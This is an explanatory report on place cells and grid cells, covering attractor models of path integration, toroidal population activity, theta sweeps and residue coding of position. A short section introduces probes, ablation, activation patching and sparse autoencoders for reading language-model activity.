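# Place cells and grid cells as a guide to spatial representation in neural networks and language models

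## Cells that signal position, and how a language model's activity is read

Place cells and grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain whose activity depends on where the animal is. A place cell is in the hippocampus and fires when the animal is in one or a few spots, called its place fields. A grid cell is in the neighboring entorhinal cortex and fires at many spots, which form a repeating triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists have studied these cells for decades as a rare case of a brain code they can describe with some precision. Other researchers now look for similar codes in artificial neural networks, including large language models, which represent places, dates and counts.

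This work draws on two ideas from the study of animal behaviour. A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places, or other items, relate to one another. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats form one. Path integration is keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when walking to the bathroom in the dark.

### The hippocampus, the entorhinal cortex and the firing map

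Each hemisphere of the human brain has one hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe. The entorhinal cortex borders it and links it to the neocortex, the large folded sheet that handles the senses, movement and much else. In a rat, the entorhinal cortex is a strip along the back edge of the brain, and it supplies by far the largest input to the hippocampus. Grid cells are in its medial half. Anatomists number its layers from the surface inwards. Cells in layers II and III send their fibres into the hippocampus, and the deeper layers receive much of what the hippocampus sends back. *Grid cells and cortical representation* (Moser, Roudi and colleagues, 2014) treats the region as a way to study cortical computation because its firing patterns, such as the triangular lattice of grid cells, depend more on the local circuit than on incoming sensory signals.

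Neurons communicate by spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond. To record them in a moving animal, experimenters use a small drive fixed to the skull to lower fine wires into the brain, a few hundredths of a millimetre at a time, until the tips sit beside active cells. Many laboratories use tetrodes, bundles of four wires. A spike looks larger on the wire nearest to the cell that fired it, so experimenters can identify the cell by comparing the spike's size on all four wires. Meanwhile, a camera tracks a light on the animal's head.

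A firing map combines the two records. The experimenter divides the floor into small squares and, for each square *x*, divides the number of spikes *n*(*x*) by the time *t*(*x*) that the animal spent there to get a firing rate *r*(*x*) = *n*(*x*)/*t*(*x*). Without this division, places where the rat lingered would show up as hot spots. The map is a two-dimensional tuning curve, which shows how strongly a cell responds to each value of a variable. To check for a lattice, the experimenter slides a copy of the map over the original and computes the correlation at every shift. A grid cell produces a central peak surrounded by six others. A common "gridness" score then correlates this picture with rotated copies of itself and subtracts the correlations at 30, 90 and 150 degrees from those at 60 and 120, so that a hexagonal pattern scores high and a square one low.

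### From place cells to grid cells

*The hippocampus as a spatial map* (O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, 1971) reported the first, limited evidence for cells that signal position. Of 76 neurons recorded in 23 rats, eight fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of a 24 by 36 centimetre platform and facing a particular way. The recordings did not separate the effects of position, direction and touch. The clearest example fired only if the rat pointed in one of two neighbouring directions while the experimenter's hand held it by the shoulders. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky were persuaded that the cells responded to place because they could seldom find a single cue behind a cell's preference. Rotating the platform, switching off fans and blocking parts of the view mostly had no effect. They proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a spatial map, and that the cells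 for the current position, combined with a signal of movement, would activate the cells for the next one. Loss of the map would explain why rats with hippocampal damage do badly in mazes.

O'Keefe's 1976 follow-up strengthened the evidence for place fields. Place cells fire less than once a second over most of the floor but, in some cases, more than a hundred times a second inside the field. The fields also change when the environment does, which neuroscientists call remapping. Some hippocampal cells fire at particular moments in an interval instead of at particular locations.

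Researchers discovered grid cells only when they recorded from the right part of the entorhinal cortex and gave the rats more room. In *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005) let rats chase food pellets in a circular enclosure two metres across. Every principal neuron (an excitatory cell that sends signals to other regions) they isolated in layer II of that area fired at the corners of equilateral triangles covering the whole floor. The distance between neighbouring firing fields ranged from 39 to 73 centimetres across cells but varied by only about 3 centimetres within a cell. In a larger enclosure, each cell had more fields at the same density. Cells recorded on the same tetrode shared spacing and orientation and differed only in phase, meaning that their grids were shifted relative to one another.

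When Hafting and colleagues rotated a cue card on the wall by 90 degrees, the grids of all 24 cells tested rotated with it. When they switched off the lights for half an hour, 33 cells kept their grids at the same spacing, though the fields blurred or drifted a little. Landmarks therefore set the grid's position and orientation, but the pattern persists without sight. Hafting and colleagues thought the pattern probably came from path integration. Most modellers now explain it with a continuous attractor network, a circuit that holds a bump of activity and shifts it as the animal moves.

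Researchers took longer to settle whether all grid cells belong to one continuous map. Earlier studies had recorded about 10 to 20 grid cells per animal, according to *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, too few to reveal gaps in spacings that range from 20 or 30 centimetres to several metres. In *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (2012), Stensola, Stensola and colleagues reported on 968 grid cells from 15 rats, with up to 186 in a single animal. In one rat, the spacings of 62 cells clustered around 39, 48, 65 and 98 centimetres, more strongly than in shuffled data, and each cluster had its own orientation. These clusters are called grid modules. Cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation that differ only by a shift. The researchers found at most four or five modules in any rat, with the spacing growing by a factor of about 1.42 from one to the next.

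### Direction, boundaries and speed

To follow movement, a position code needs other signals, and researchers have recorded cells that carry several of them. Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats*, found that about 26% of the cells in a region beside the hippocampus fire when the head points within a particular range of about 90 degrees, wherever the rat stands. Each cell's preferred direction was the same throughout the chamber, which rules out a simple response to one nearby landmark.

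Boundary cells fire when an animal is at a set distance and direction from a wall or edge, whichever way it faces. Models had predicted these cells to explain why stretching a box stretches the place fields in it. *Boundary Vector Cells in the Subiculum of the Hippocampal Formation* (Lever, Burton and colleagues, 2009) then reported 36 of them in rats. A sheer drop triggered the cells about as well as a wall did.

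Speed cells fire more often when an animal runs faster. Kropff, Carmichael and colleagues (2015), in *Speed cells in medial entorhinal cortex*, separated speed from position by putting rats in a floorless car that made them run along a track at a set speed.

Conjunctive cells are grid cells that fire at their grid locations only when the animal faces a certain direction. In rats, they make up 66% of the grid cells in layer III and 90% in layer V, while recordings in layer II found none.

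Many medial entorhinal cells fit none of the named types. Of 2,497 that Kropff and colleagues recorded in an open box, 21% passed their test for grid cells, 16% for head-direction cells, 15% for speed cells and 4% for boundary cells. Even if no cell passed more than one test, over 40% passed none.

Any theory of grid cells has four facts to explain:

1. Each grid cell fires on a hexagonal lattice, in which every field has six neighbours at equal distances.
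2. The cells of one module have the same lattice, shifted but not rotated, and their shifts cover all possible phases evenly.
3. One animal has several modules, each with its own spacing.
4. Alongside the pure grid cells of a module are conjunctive cells, which fire on the module's lattice and also prefer a direction.

A model that yields hexagons and nothing else has explained only the best-known of these.

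Place cells occur in rodents, bats, monkeys and humans. Researchers have found grid cells in rats, mice, bats and monkeys. In monkeys, the lattice can cover the scene the animal looks at instead of the floor. The evidence for grid cells in humans comes from a few electrode recordings in patients' brains and from brain scans in which the entorhinal signal rises and falls six times as the direction of virtual running turns full circle. The scans fit a population of grid cells but do not show single ones. Head-direction cells occur in rats, monkeys and bats, and fruit flies have a comparable ring of neurons for heading. Quanta Magazine's *How Animals Build a Sense of Direction* (2026) describes recordings from six bats flying over a remote island, where landmarks, not the stars or the Earth's magnetic field, set the internal compass. The recordings of boundary, speed and conjunctive cells described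 above all come from rats. In 2014 John O'Keefe shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser, who led the grid-cell work.

### How researchers read a language model

A large language model is an artificial neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Researchers can read every number in the network, run the same input twice, and change one value between the runs, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. However, it is hard to know what the numbers represent.

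A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

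Attention heads in each layer move information between tokens. Each head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current token's residual stream. The rest of the layer consists of simpler elements that work on one token at a time. In this report, "unit" means one element of an artificial network, and "cell" means a biological cell. A unit can have a tuning curve, as a cell can, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers more often look for directions in the whole vector.

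The simplest tool for reading a model's activity is the linear probe, a small model that estimates a variable *y* from the activity *x* by a weighted sum, *y* ≈ *w*·*x* + *b*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model keeps track of singular and plural subjects. She collects a few thousand sentence openings, stores the residual stream at the last token of each, and fits *w* and *b* so that the sum is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe is right on 95% of openings that were not used to fit it, the residual stream contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

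Despite that result, the probe may be detecting other plural nouns instead of the subject's number, if plural subjects in the sample tended to come with them. Testing it on openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the two nouns differ in number, would reveal this. A more serious problem is that the model may not use the direction the probe found when it chooses between "is" and "are".

To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, the researcher has to change the model's activity. Ablation does this by removing part of the activity. To ablate the probe's direction, she replaces *x* with *x* − (*w*·*x*/|*w*|²)*w*. For an example with two numbers instead of thousands, let *w* = (2, −1), *b* = 0 and *x* = (3, 1). The probe's sum is 5, which means plural. Ablation turns *x* into (1, 2), which makes the sum 0, and the part of *x* at right angles to *w* doesn't change.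 If the model now writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the direction mattered. If nothing changes, the model may still hold the same information along another direction.

Activation patching is often a cleaner test than ablation. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", copies the vector from one layer and one token into a run on "The keys to the cabinet", and checks whether the continuation changes from "are" to "is". The copied vector is one the model produced itself, whereas an ablated vector may be unlike anything later layers normally receive, so the errors that follow may reflect general damage.

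A probe can find only what its user has labelled. Sparse dictionary methods, most commonly sparse autoencoders, start without labels. They approximate each vector as a sum *x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, using a long list of learned directions *d*. A training penalty keeps most of the amounts *a* at zero for any given input. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out its meaning from the texts on which it is active. Some features are active over one stretch of a continuous variable, much as a place cell fires in one stretch of a corridor. The method itself favours such features, so this resemblance needs careful interpretation. When a model represents a variable as a smooth curve in its activity, called a feature manifold, a sparse dictionary tends to split the curve into segments, and the number of segments depends partly on how many features the researcher allowed.

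## How grid cells keep track of movement

A grid cell fires at the same locations regardless of the rat's speed or direction, so some circuit must turn movement into position. A continuous attractor network can do this, and a one-dimensional version with a dozen position cells is enough to explain nearly all of the idea.

### A ring of twelve cells

A simple model has twelve cells arranged in a circle and numbered like the hours on a clock. Each cell excites its near neighbours and inhibits the others. If cell 3 is the most active, it keeps cells 2 and 4 active, they keep cell 3 active, and together they silence the rest of the ring. This bump of activity stays centred on cell 3 without any outside signal. Since all twelve cells have the same pattern of connections, the bump could sit on any of them, and with many more cells it could sit almost anywhere along a continuous circle. The circuit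 is called an "attractor" because stray activity elsewhere on the ring dies away and leaves the single bump.

These cells can hold a position, but to change it the circuit needs two more rings of twelve conjunctive cells, one for east and one for west. Cell 3 excites its two counterparts, east 3 and west 3. Each connects back one place over, so east 3 excites cell 4 and west 3 excites cell 2. While the rat stands still, the two pushes cancel. When it runs east, cells that signal direction and speed excite the whole east ring. Only east 3 also receives input from the bump, so it fires hardest. Cell 4 then receives more excitation than cell 2, and the bump shifts to cell 4. The bump now excites east 4, which pushes it on to cell 5. When the rat runs faster, the push is stronger and the bump moves more places per second.

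Suppose each cell on the ring represents 4 centimetres of floor, and the bump of activity starts at cell 3. If the rat runs 20 centimetres east and then 8 centimetres back, the bump moves five cells forward and two back, to cell 6. It is now three cells from where it began, which matches the rat's true distance of 12 centimetres from its starting point. Tracking position this way, from the animal's own movement and without landmarks, is called path integration.

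After 48 centimetres the bump has gone all the way round the ring. On a two-metre track, cell 3 fires at the start and again at 48, 96, 144 and 192 centimetres, which is a grid in one dimension. If a weaker push moved the bump one place every 6 centimetres, the spacing would grow to 72 centimetres with no change to the connections within the ring. The ring alone doesn't show how many times the bump has gone round, but several modules with different spacings remove most of that ambiguity.

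### From a ring to a torus

A floor has two dimensions, so the ring becomes a sheet of cells, with conjunctive cells for north and south as well as east and west. A bump that leaves the sheet at the east edge has to reappear at the west edge, and likewise for north and south. Joining the east and west edges turns the sheet into a tube, and joining the tube's two ends turns it into a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If the sheet were square, a single bump would make each cell fire on a square lattice. A triangular lattice requires a rhombus with angles of 60 and 120 degrees.

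Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, let the triangles form by themselves. Their sheet has 128 by 128 cells and holds many bumps at once. Each cell inhibits a ring of cells around it, and if the inhibition is strong enough, the activity breaks up into separate blobs that settle into a triangular lattice. The activity *s*ᵢ of cell *i* follows the equation

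τ d*s*ᵢ/d*t* + *s*ᵢ = *f*( Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ + *B*ᵢ )

The right-hand side is the drive to the cell. It sums the activity *s*ⱼ of every other cell, weighted by the connection *W*ᵢⱼ from cell *j* to cell *i*, and adds an outside input *B*ᵢ. The function *f* turns negative totals into zero, because a cell's firing rate cannot be negative. The left-hand side makes the cell's activity approach this drive gradually, with a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds, and decay to zero without any drive.

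The connections depend only on distance and direction across the sheet:

*W*ᵢⱼ = *W*₀(**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ − *l* **e**ⱼ), with *W*₀(**x**) = *a* exp(−γ|**x**|²) − exp(−β|**x**|²)

Here **x**ᵢ and **x**ⱼ are the positions of the two cells on the sheet. With Burak and Fiete's values (*a* = 1, and γ 5% larger than β), *W*₀ is zero at its centre, most negative about seven cells out, and close to zero again far away, so all the connections are inhibitory. The term *l* **e**ⱼ is the shift from the ring example. Each cell has a preferred direction (north, south, east or west), given by the arrow **e**ⱼ, and its output pattern is centred *l* = 2 cells away in that direction. An east cell therefore has the weakest inhibitory effect on the cells just to its east, so the blob can move there.

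The rat's movement affects the network through each cell's outside input, *B*ᵢ = *A*(**x**ᵢ)(1 + α **e**ᵢ·**v**), where **e**ᵢ is the cell's preferred direction, **v** is the rat's velocity in metres per second and α is about 0.103. On a torus, *A* is 1 everywhere. When the rat runs east at half a metre per second, east cells receive an input of 1.05, west cells 0.95, and north and south cells 1. This 5% change is enough to move the whole lattice of blobs east. Unlike the ring example, this model has no separate population of pure grid cells, because every cell has a slight preference for one direction.

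Burak and Fiete drove the network with the recorded path of a rat that travelled 260 metres over 20 minutes. At the end, the position implied by the blobs of activity was less than 15 centimetres off, compared with a grid spacing of 48 centimetres, and single cells had clean triangular firing maps. Even a torus of 40 by 40 cells tracked position well enough to produce clear grids.

An open sheet, whose edges do not join, was much harder to get right. Its lattice could rotate, and in some versions it stuck whenever the rat moved slower than about 10 centimetres per second. On a torus, all shifted versions of the pattern are equally stable, so even a small push moves it. The edges of an open sheet make some positions slightly more stable than others, and the pattern gets stuck there. Burak and Fiete could match the torus only by fading the input gradually towards the edges and using about 10,000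 cells or more.

The model also predicted that each grid network would have many cells and each animal would have few networks, because a network needs many cells to integrate movement accurately. Stensola and colleagues later found a small number of modules in each rat, which is consistent with that prediction.

### Drift, and how walls correct it

Those results came from a network without noise. Real neurons fire irregularly, and a chance surplus of spikes on one side of a blob nudges the pattern that way. Nothing pushes it back, since the neighbouring position is just as stable. The errors add up like the steps of a random walk, with an average squared displacement of *D*Δ*t* after a time Δ*t*. Burak and Fiete found that *D* is proportional to CV²/*N*, where *N* is the number of cells and CV, the coefficient of variation, measures how irregular the gaps between spikes are (0 for perfectly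 regular firing, 1 for completely random firing). Doubling the number of cells therefore doubles the time before the network loses track of position, and halving the CV quadruples it.

In the simulations, the map counted as lost once its pattern had drifted by half a grid spacing. A toroidal network of 10,000 cells with random firing reached that point after about 400 seconds. Across the network sizes and noise levels considered plausible, integration stayed accurate for 1 to 10 minutes and 10 to 100 metres. This comfortably exceeds the range shown in behavioural experiments, in which rats headed straight home after wandering 1 to 3 metres without outside cues. These figures are upper limits because the simulations supplied a perfect velocity signal. If the brain's speed signal is 2% too high, the position estimate will run 2% ahead even with a perfect integrator.

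An animal that uses this system for longer needs outside corrections, and walls supply some. Kiah Hardcastle, Surya Ganguli and Lisa Giocomo reported in 2015 that grid cells build up error with time and distance and lose it when the animal meets a boundary. *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark*, from Neuroscience News, summarises the study. The correction depends on the direction of the wall, because touching an east wall reveals how far east the animal is but not how far north.

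*Size Matters*, a paper on how grid and boundary cells interact, describes the mechanism that Hardcastle and colleagues proposed. When the animal is at a wall, boundary cells fire together with whichever grid cells are active there, and repeated pairing strengthens the connections between them. When the animal returns to the wall, the boundary cells excite those grid cells, which moves a drifted bump back into place.

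Studies of grid cells in darkness have produced different results. Hafting and colleagues found that rats kept their grids with the lights off, though the rats could still smell and touch the enclosure. Chen, Manson and colleagues (2016) found in *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing* that grids were badly disrupted in mice exploring familiar places in complete darkness, even when head-direction cells still worked fairly well. A drifting integrator fits both results if the rats got more help from their other senses than the mice did, but neither study measured that.

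### The torus in recordings

If a module is an attractor network on a torus, its cells should produce only certain joint patterns of activity, and those patterns should form a torus. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, using probes that record from hundreds of neurons at once. They isolated 7,671 neurons in three rats and found six grid modules, each with 66 to 189 grid cells.

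At any moment, the firing rates of, say, 149 grid cells define one point in a space of 149 dimensions. Over a session, the points form a cloud. Gardner and colleagues compressed the cloud to six dimensions and measured its shape with a method called persistent cohomology. The method surrounds every point with a ball, grows all the balls, and records which holes appear and how long they last before the balls fill them. Holes that arise by chance fill quickly. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, leaves four long-lasting features: a single connected piece, two loops (one around the tube and one around the central hole), and one enclosed cavity. While the rats foraged in an open box, all six modules had these four features, and each feature outlasted anything in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

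That result alone does not show what makes the cells fire, because any set of cells that share one lattice and differ only by a shift will trace out a torus as the animal covers the floor. Recordings from conditions in which movement over an open floor could not produce the torus are more informative. On an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, the grids of single cells were distorted, yet the torus remained, and each cell fired at nearly the same place on it as before (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.01 for shuffled data). In sleep, when the rat was not moving, the torus persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. A model in which grid cells inherit their pattern from incoming spatial signals does not predict this. One module had no torus in either kind of sleep, possibly because only 72 of its cells were available.

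*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports that the torus also appeared in the grid cell activity of mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. But di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key part in whether the torus appears in the data. Shifting spikes by about a tenth of a second did little to disrupt it.

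Attractor connections tie the cells of a module together, so two cells that usually fire together should keep doing so even when their grid patterns break down. Almog, Tocker and colleagues (2019), in *During hippocampal inactivation, grid cells maintain synchrony*, confirmed this in rats whose grid patterns disappeared after the experimenters silenced the hippocampus. Apparently, input from the hippocampus helps anchor the grid to the room, while the relations between grid cells come from elsewhere.

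### The shifted connections

In the ring example, east 3 connects to cell 4 and not to cell 3. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, tested indirectly whether real conjunctive cells have such shifted connections. They recorded from 16 rats and compared the spike times of 1.4 million pairs of cells. They counted a pair as probably connected if one cell consistently fired 0.7 to 4.7 milliseconds before the other, which is about the delay of a single connection. Of 49,091 pairs with a conjunctive cell and a pure grid cell, 188 met this test.

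The researchers compared the grids of 85 such pairs. The pure cell's grid was displaced from the conjunctive cell's by about 26% of the grid spacing, and the displacement tended to be in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction (r = 0.62). The two directions differed by only 0.4 degrees on average, but individual pairs varied widely (standard deviation 55 degrees). Unconnected pairs had no comparable alignment.

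Contrary to what the layers of the entorhinal cortex suggested, 86% of the direction-tuned cells that fired in time with the local rhythm were in the parasubiculum, a neighbouring region that projects strongly to entorhinal layer II. Almost all the inferred connections went to the kind of grid cell found in that layer.

The wiring is the most specific evidence for the attractor account, since few other theories predict a displacement in that direction. But the wiring is inferred from timing, and only for a few dozen pairs in a circuit of thousands of cells.

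### Animals without working grids, and animals finding their way home

None of this proves that animals use grid cells for path integration. Gil, Ancau and colleagues (2017), in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, removed NMDA receptors, which neurons need for some kinds of signalling and learning, from the region behind the hippocampus that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid cells but spared the other spatially tuned cells in the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus, and the mice became worse at path integration. The selectivity matters because damage to the whole region would also disable the head-direction and boundary cells. However, the receptors were missing from every kind of neuron there, so some neurons outside the recorded types may have contributed to the deficit.

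Similar evidence comes from mice genetically modified to model Alzheimer's disease, whose grids are disrupted. *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* reports that when adult mice of this strain returned to a refuge in complete darkness after finding food, they first reached the wall at the refuge 29% of the time, compared with 57% for healthy adults. The groups were small (nine and eight adults), and the disease model damages more than grid cells.

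Peng, Throm and colleagues recorded 931 grid cells in 17 mice during path integration (*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, 2025). Each mouse left a home base, searched an arena for a lever that the experimenters kept moving, pressed it, and ran home for food. Some trials were in total darkness, and on these the mice made larger errors on the way home after longer searches.

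During this task the ordinary grid maps disappeared. The firing map of a typical cell correlated at 0.81 between two foraging sessions, but at 0.01 between foraging and the dark trials. The cells still fired in a coordinated way, however. Across 1,863 pairs, the strength of joint firing in the dark correlated at 0.89 with its strength during foraging. Peng and colleagues trained a decoder on the foraging data to read the bump's movement across the torus, and in all 24 sessions it recovered the mouse's direction of movement in the dark better than chance.

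The maps vanished because the grid kept changing its anchor. In 23 of the 24 sessions, the grid was anchored to the room at first, then shifted to a new position anchored to the lever when the mouse got there. It also rotated slowly during the search, and the rotation predicted the direction in which the mouse set off for home. This correlation links drift in the grid to the animal's own mistakes, which the disruption experiments could not do. The results also count against the common view that grid cells form one fixed coordinate system for a whole environment.

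### The oscillatory-interference model

Neil Burgess, Caswell Barry and John O'Keefe proposed an influential version of the main rival explanation in 2007. In it, each grid cell produces its own firing fields by combining rhythms, without a bump or a network. One rhythm is steady and follows theta, the 8-to-10-hertz oscillation that dominates the region while a rat runs. The other speeds up in proportion to how fast the rat moves in a particular direction.

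If the second rhythm gains two cycles for every metre the rat travels east, then at half a metre per second it runs one cycle per second faster than the first. The two rhythms align once a second, or every 50 centimetres. At a quarter of a metre per second they align every two seconds, again every 50 centimetres. A cell that fires when the rhythms align fires in parallel bands 50 centimetres apart, whatever the rat's speed. Three sets of these bands, at 60 degrees to each other, cross at the points of a triangular lattice. Some artificial networks trained to navigate contain units with similar parallel bands.

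The oscillatory interference model accounts for the close relation between grid cells and theta, which early attractor models left out, and it needs far fewer neurons. Burak and Fiete object that it requires the rhythms to keep perfect time. Recorded theta slips by half a cycle within about ten cycles, or roughly a second, and a cell relying on it can then no longer track position. Cells would also lose track independently of one another, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that pairs of grid cells keep their relations through sleep, darkness and the loss of the grid itself.

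Conjunctive cells also count against the model in which each cell computes its lattice alone, because that model does not require a second population with the same lattice plus a preferred direction. In the attractor account, these cells shift the activity pattern as the animal moves, and the circuit cannot work without them. Their existence alone is not decisive, because they could serve some other purpose, but the displaced connections that Vollan and colleagues inferred are the ones the attractor account needs.

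Attractor models have since incorporated theta. *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Burgess, 2025) describes a simulation that combines a bump of activity with theta and with adaptation, in which cells that have just fired become harder to excite. Adaptation makes the bump unstable in its current position, so it keeps sliding to one side.

### Sweeps towards a moving target

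Real grid cells do something similar, as Vollan and colleagues also found in 2025. Averaged over seconds, the bump follows the rat. But within a single theta cycle, which lasts about an eighth of a second, it starts near the animal and moves outwards by about 22 centimetres, at about 24 degrees to one side of where the head points. On the next cycle it usually moves to the other side. These sweeps follow a direction signal from the parasubiculum that alternates between left and right in the same way. They reach places the rat has never visited, such as the gaps between the spokes of the wagon-wheel track.

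In August 2026 the same group reported in *Science* that the sweeps, which had at first looked like a fixed scanning routine, track moving targets (Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*). The rats chased a piece of food that an experimenter swung about on a fishing rod. During the chase, the sweeps narrowed, came faster, and pointed at the food instead of alternating around the head, according to *The Brain's Searchlight*, an account in Norwegian SciTech News from the researchers' own university. When a rat lost the food and then found it again, the sweeps turned towards it before the head did.

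In the rare moments when the food passed behind the rat, the animal had to turn one way while the food went on the other way. The sweeps followed the food, which suggests that they don't reflect only the preparation of the next movement. To test whether the moving food was driving the signal through the senses, the researchers sent rats down a dead-end tunnel too narrow to turn round in, where nothing moved. Just before a rat began to back out, the direction signal swung by 180 degrees towards the exit, while the rat's head still faced the other way. Ordinary head-direction cells in the thalamus and the presubiculum stayed aligned with the head throughout.

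*New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports two further studies by independent teams that found sweeps towards goals in hippocampal place cells. In one, the sweeps pointed to the goal even when the maze blocked the way there. Edvard Moser, a senior member of the *Science* team, told Mesa that he thinks the sweeps are a form of attention. He said that proving this would require showing that the animal neglects other places at the same time.

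The finding raises a difficulty for path integration. In the ring example, the direction signal moves the bump because the rat is moving. In the chase, the same kind of signal moves the bump towards a piece of food while the rat may be sitting still. This happens ten times a second, and something must bring the bump back each time for the network to keep its estimate of the rat's own position. In the simulation Burgess describes, changing sensory input moves the bump along with the animal, without a self-motion signal. This avoids the problem but leaves out path integration. Moser told Mesa that the mechanism behind the sweeps is still unclear.

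## Why the grid code repeats, and how much position it holds

The cells of one grid module show where the animal is within a tile of their repeating pattern, but not which tile it is in. The largest spacings in a rat are probably between 1 and 10 metres, while wild rats forage over distances of 100 metres to a kilometre. Fiete, Burak and Brookings showed in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (2008) that several modules with different spacings can together determine position over such distances. Each module in effect gives the remainder when position is divided by its spacing, and engineers had already used arithmetic on such remainders in computer hardware.

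### Position as a set of remainders

Suppose an animal in a corridor with positions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on has three grid modules, with periods of 3, 4 and 5 positions. The period-3 module has three cells, and the remainder after dividing the position by 3 determines which one is active. The period-4 and period-5 modules work the same way with four and five cells. At position 17 the remainders are 2, 1 and 2. No other position below 60 has that combination, because 60 is the smallest positive number divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The twelve grid cells can therefore distinguish 60 positions, while twelve place cells with one field each can distinguish 12.

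A residue code stores a number as its remainders after division by several periods. With periods 3, 4 and 5, the position is the remainder of 40*a* + 45*b* + 36*c* after division by 60, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the three stored remainders. The weight 40 is a multiple of both 4 and 5 and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it affects only the period-3 module. In the same way, 45 affects only the period-4 module and 36 only the period-5 module. For (2, 1, 2), the sum is 197, so the position is 17.

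The range is longest when no two periods share a common factor. Modules with periods 4 and 6 share a factor of 2, so they repeat together after 12 positions instead of 24. Without shared factors, the range is the product of the periods, while the number of cells, with one per remainder, is only their sum. In an example from Fiete and colleagues, periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 cover more than a million positions with 80 cells.

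The code is also easy to update. If the animal takes one step forward from 17, each module adds 1 to its own remainder, and (2, 1, 2) becomes (0, 2, 3), the code for 18. The period-3 module wraps round from 2 to 0 without affecting the others. In decimal, by contrast, adding 4 to 97 overflows the units, which changes the tens and then the hundreds. A brain that stored position in decimal would need connections to carry these overflows. With a residue code, each module can be a separate attractor circuit that receives the same movement signal and moves its own bump.

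Fiete and colleagues point out that a residue code has another advantage over a system like decimal, because its periods can all be of similar size. The leftmost digit of a six-digit number changes 100,000 times more slowly than the rightmost, so a neural version of decimal would need circuits whose properties differ by the same factor.

### How far the code reaches with noisy cells

Real spacings are not whole numbers, and a module of noisy neurons locates the animal only roughly within its period. Fiete and colleagues illustrate this with periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres. If the phases (the positions within each period) are exact, their combination does not repeat for more than 23 metres. But 108 centimetres from the start, the phases are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 centimetres, so a decoder accurate to 1 centimetre cannot distinguish this spot from the start, where all three are zero.

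They then calculated the range for twelve modules with spacings from 30 to 74 centimetres, assuming that each module locates the animal to within a fifth of its period. The code remained unambiguous across 2,000 metres in each direction, at a resolution of 6 centimetres. Even with a generous estimate of 5,000 cells per module, this takes about 60,000 neurons, fewer than the roughly 100,000 in the rat's entorhinal cortex. Place cells with single fields would need about 10 billion neurons to cover the same area at the same resolution. The rat hippocampus has about a million, enough to cover 20 by 20 metres at that resolution.

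Stensola and colleagues found at most four or five modules in a rat, and nobody has found twelve. In the calculation by Fiete and colleagues, each additional module multiplied the range by about 2.7, so going from twelve modules to five would cut it about a thousandfold, to some 2 metres. The spacings that Stensola and colleagues measured in one rat (39, 48, 65 and 98 centimetres) lead to a similar figure. Five periods of the smallest module make 195 centimetres, four of the next make 192, three of the next 195, and two of the largest 196. In a one-dimensional version of the code, all four modules would therefore have almost the same activity at two spots 195 centimetres apart.

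On a real floor, the lattices of different modules are also rotated relative to one another, which breaks up some of these coincidences. The rat may also have had modules that the electrodes missed. Even so, the 2-kilometre figure is best read as a theoretical capacity. It is unknown whether a rat's grid cells identify its position uniquely over its whole foraging range.

### Errors, and how spare range corrects them

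Suppose the animal is at position 17 and noise activates cell 0 of the period-3 module instead of cell 2. These cells are neighbours on their ring, so this is the smallest possible error in the module. The code is now (0, 1, 2), which decodes to 57, 40 positions away. With single-field place cells, the smallest error would move the estimate to the next position.

The size of the error also makes it easy to notice. If the corridor ends at position 19, the animal cannot be at 57, so one of the modules must be wrong. With enough spare range, the code can even reveal which one. In an example from Fiete and colleagues, the periods are 15, 17, 19 and 22, and the rat never goes beyond position 250. Any two of the four modules are then enough to identify the position. At position 200 the remainders are (5, 13, 10, 2). Suppose the period-17 module slips from 13 to 14. A decoder can leave out each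 module in turn and see where the remaining three put the rat:

- without the period-15 module, at 5,216
- without the period-19 module, at 1,850
- without the period-22 module, at 1,340
- without the period-17 module, at 200

Only the last is possible, so the decoder has found both the faulty module and the right position. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) describes the same idea geometrically. Each allowed position is the centre of a sphere in the space of all phases, and a decoder can correct any error that stays inside that sphere. The spheres can be larger when the code uses less of its range.

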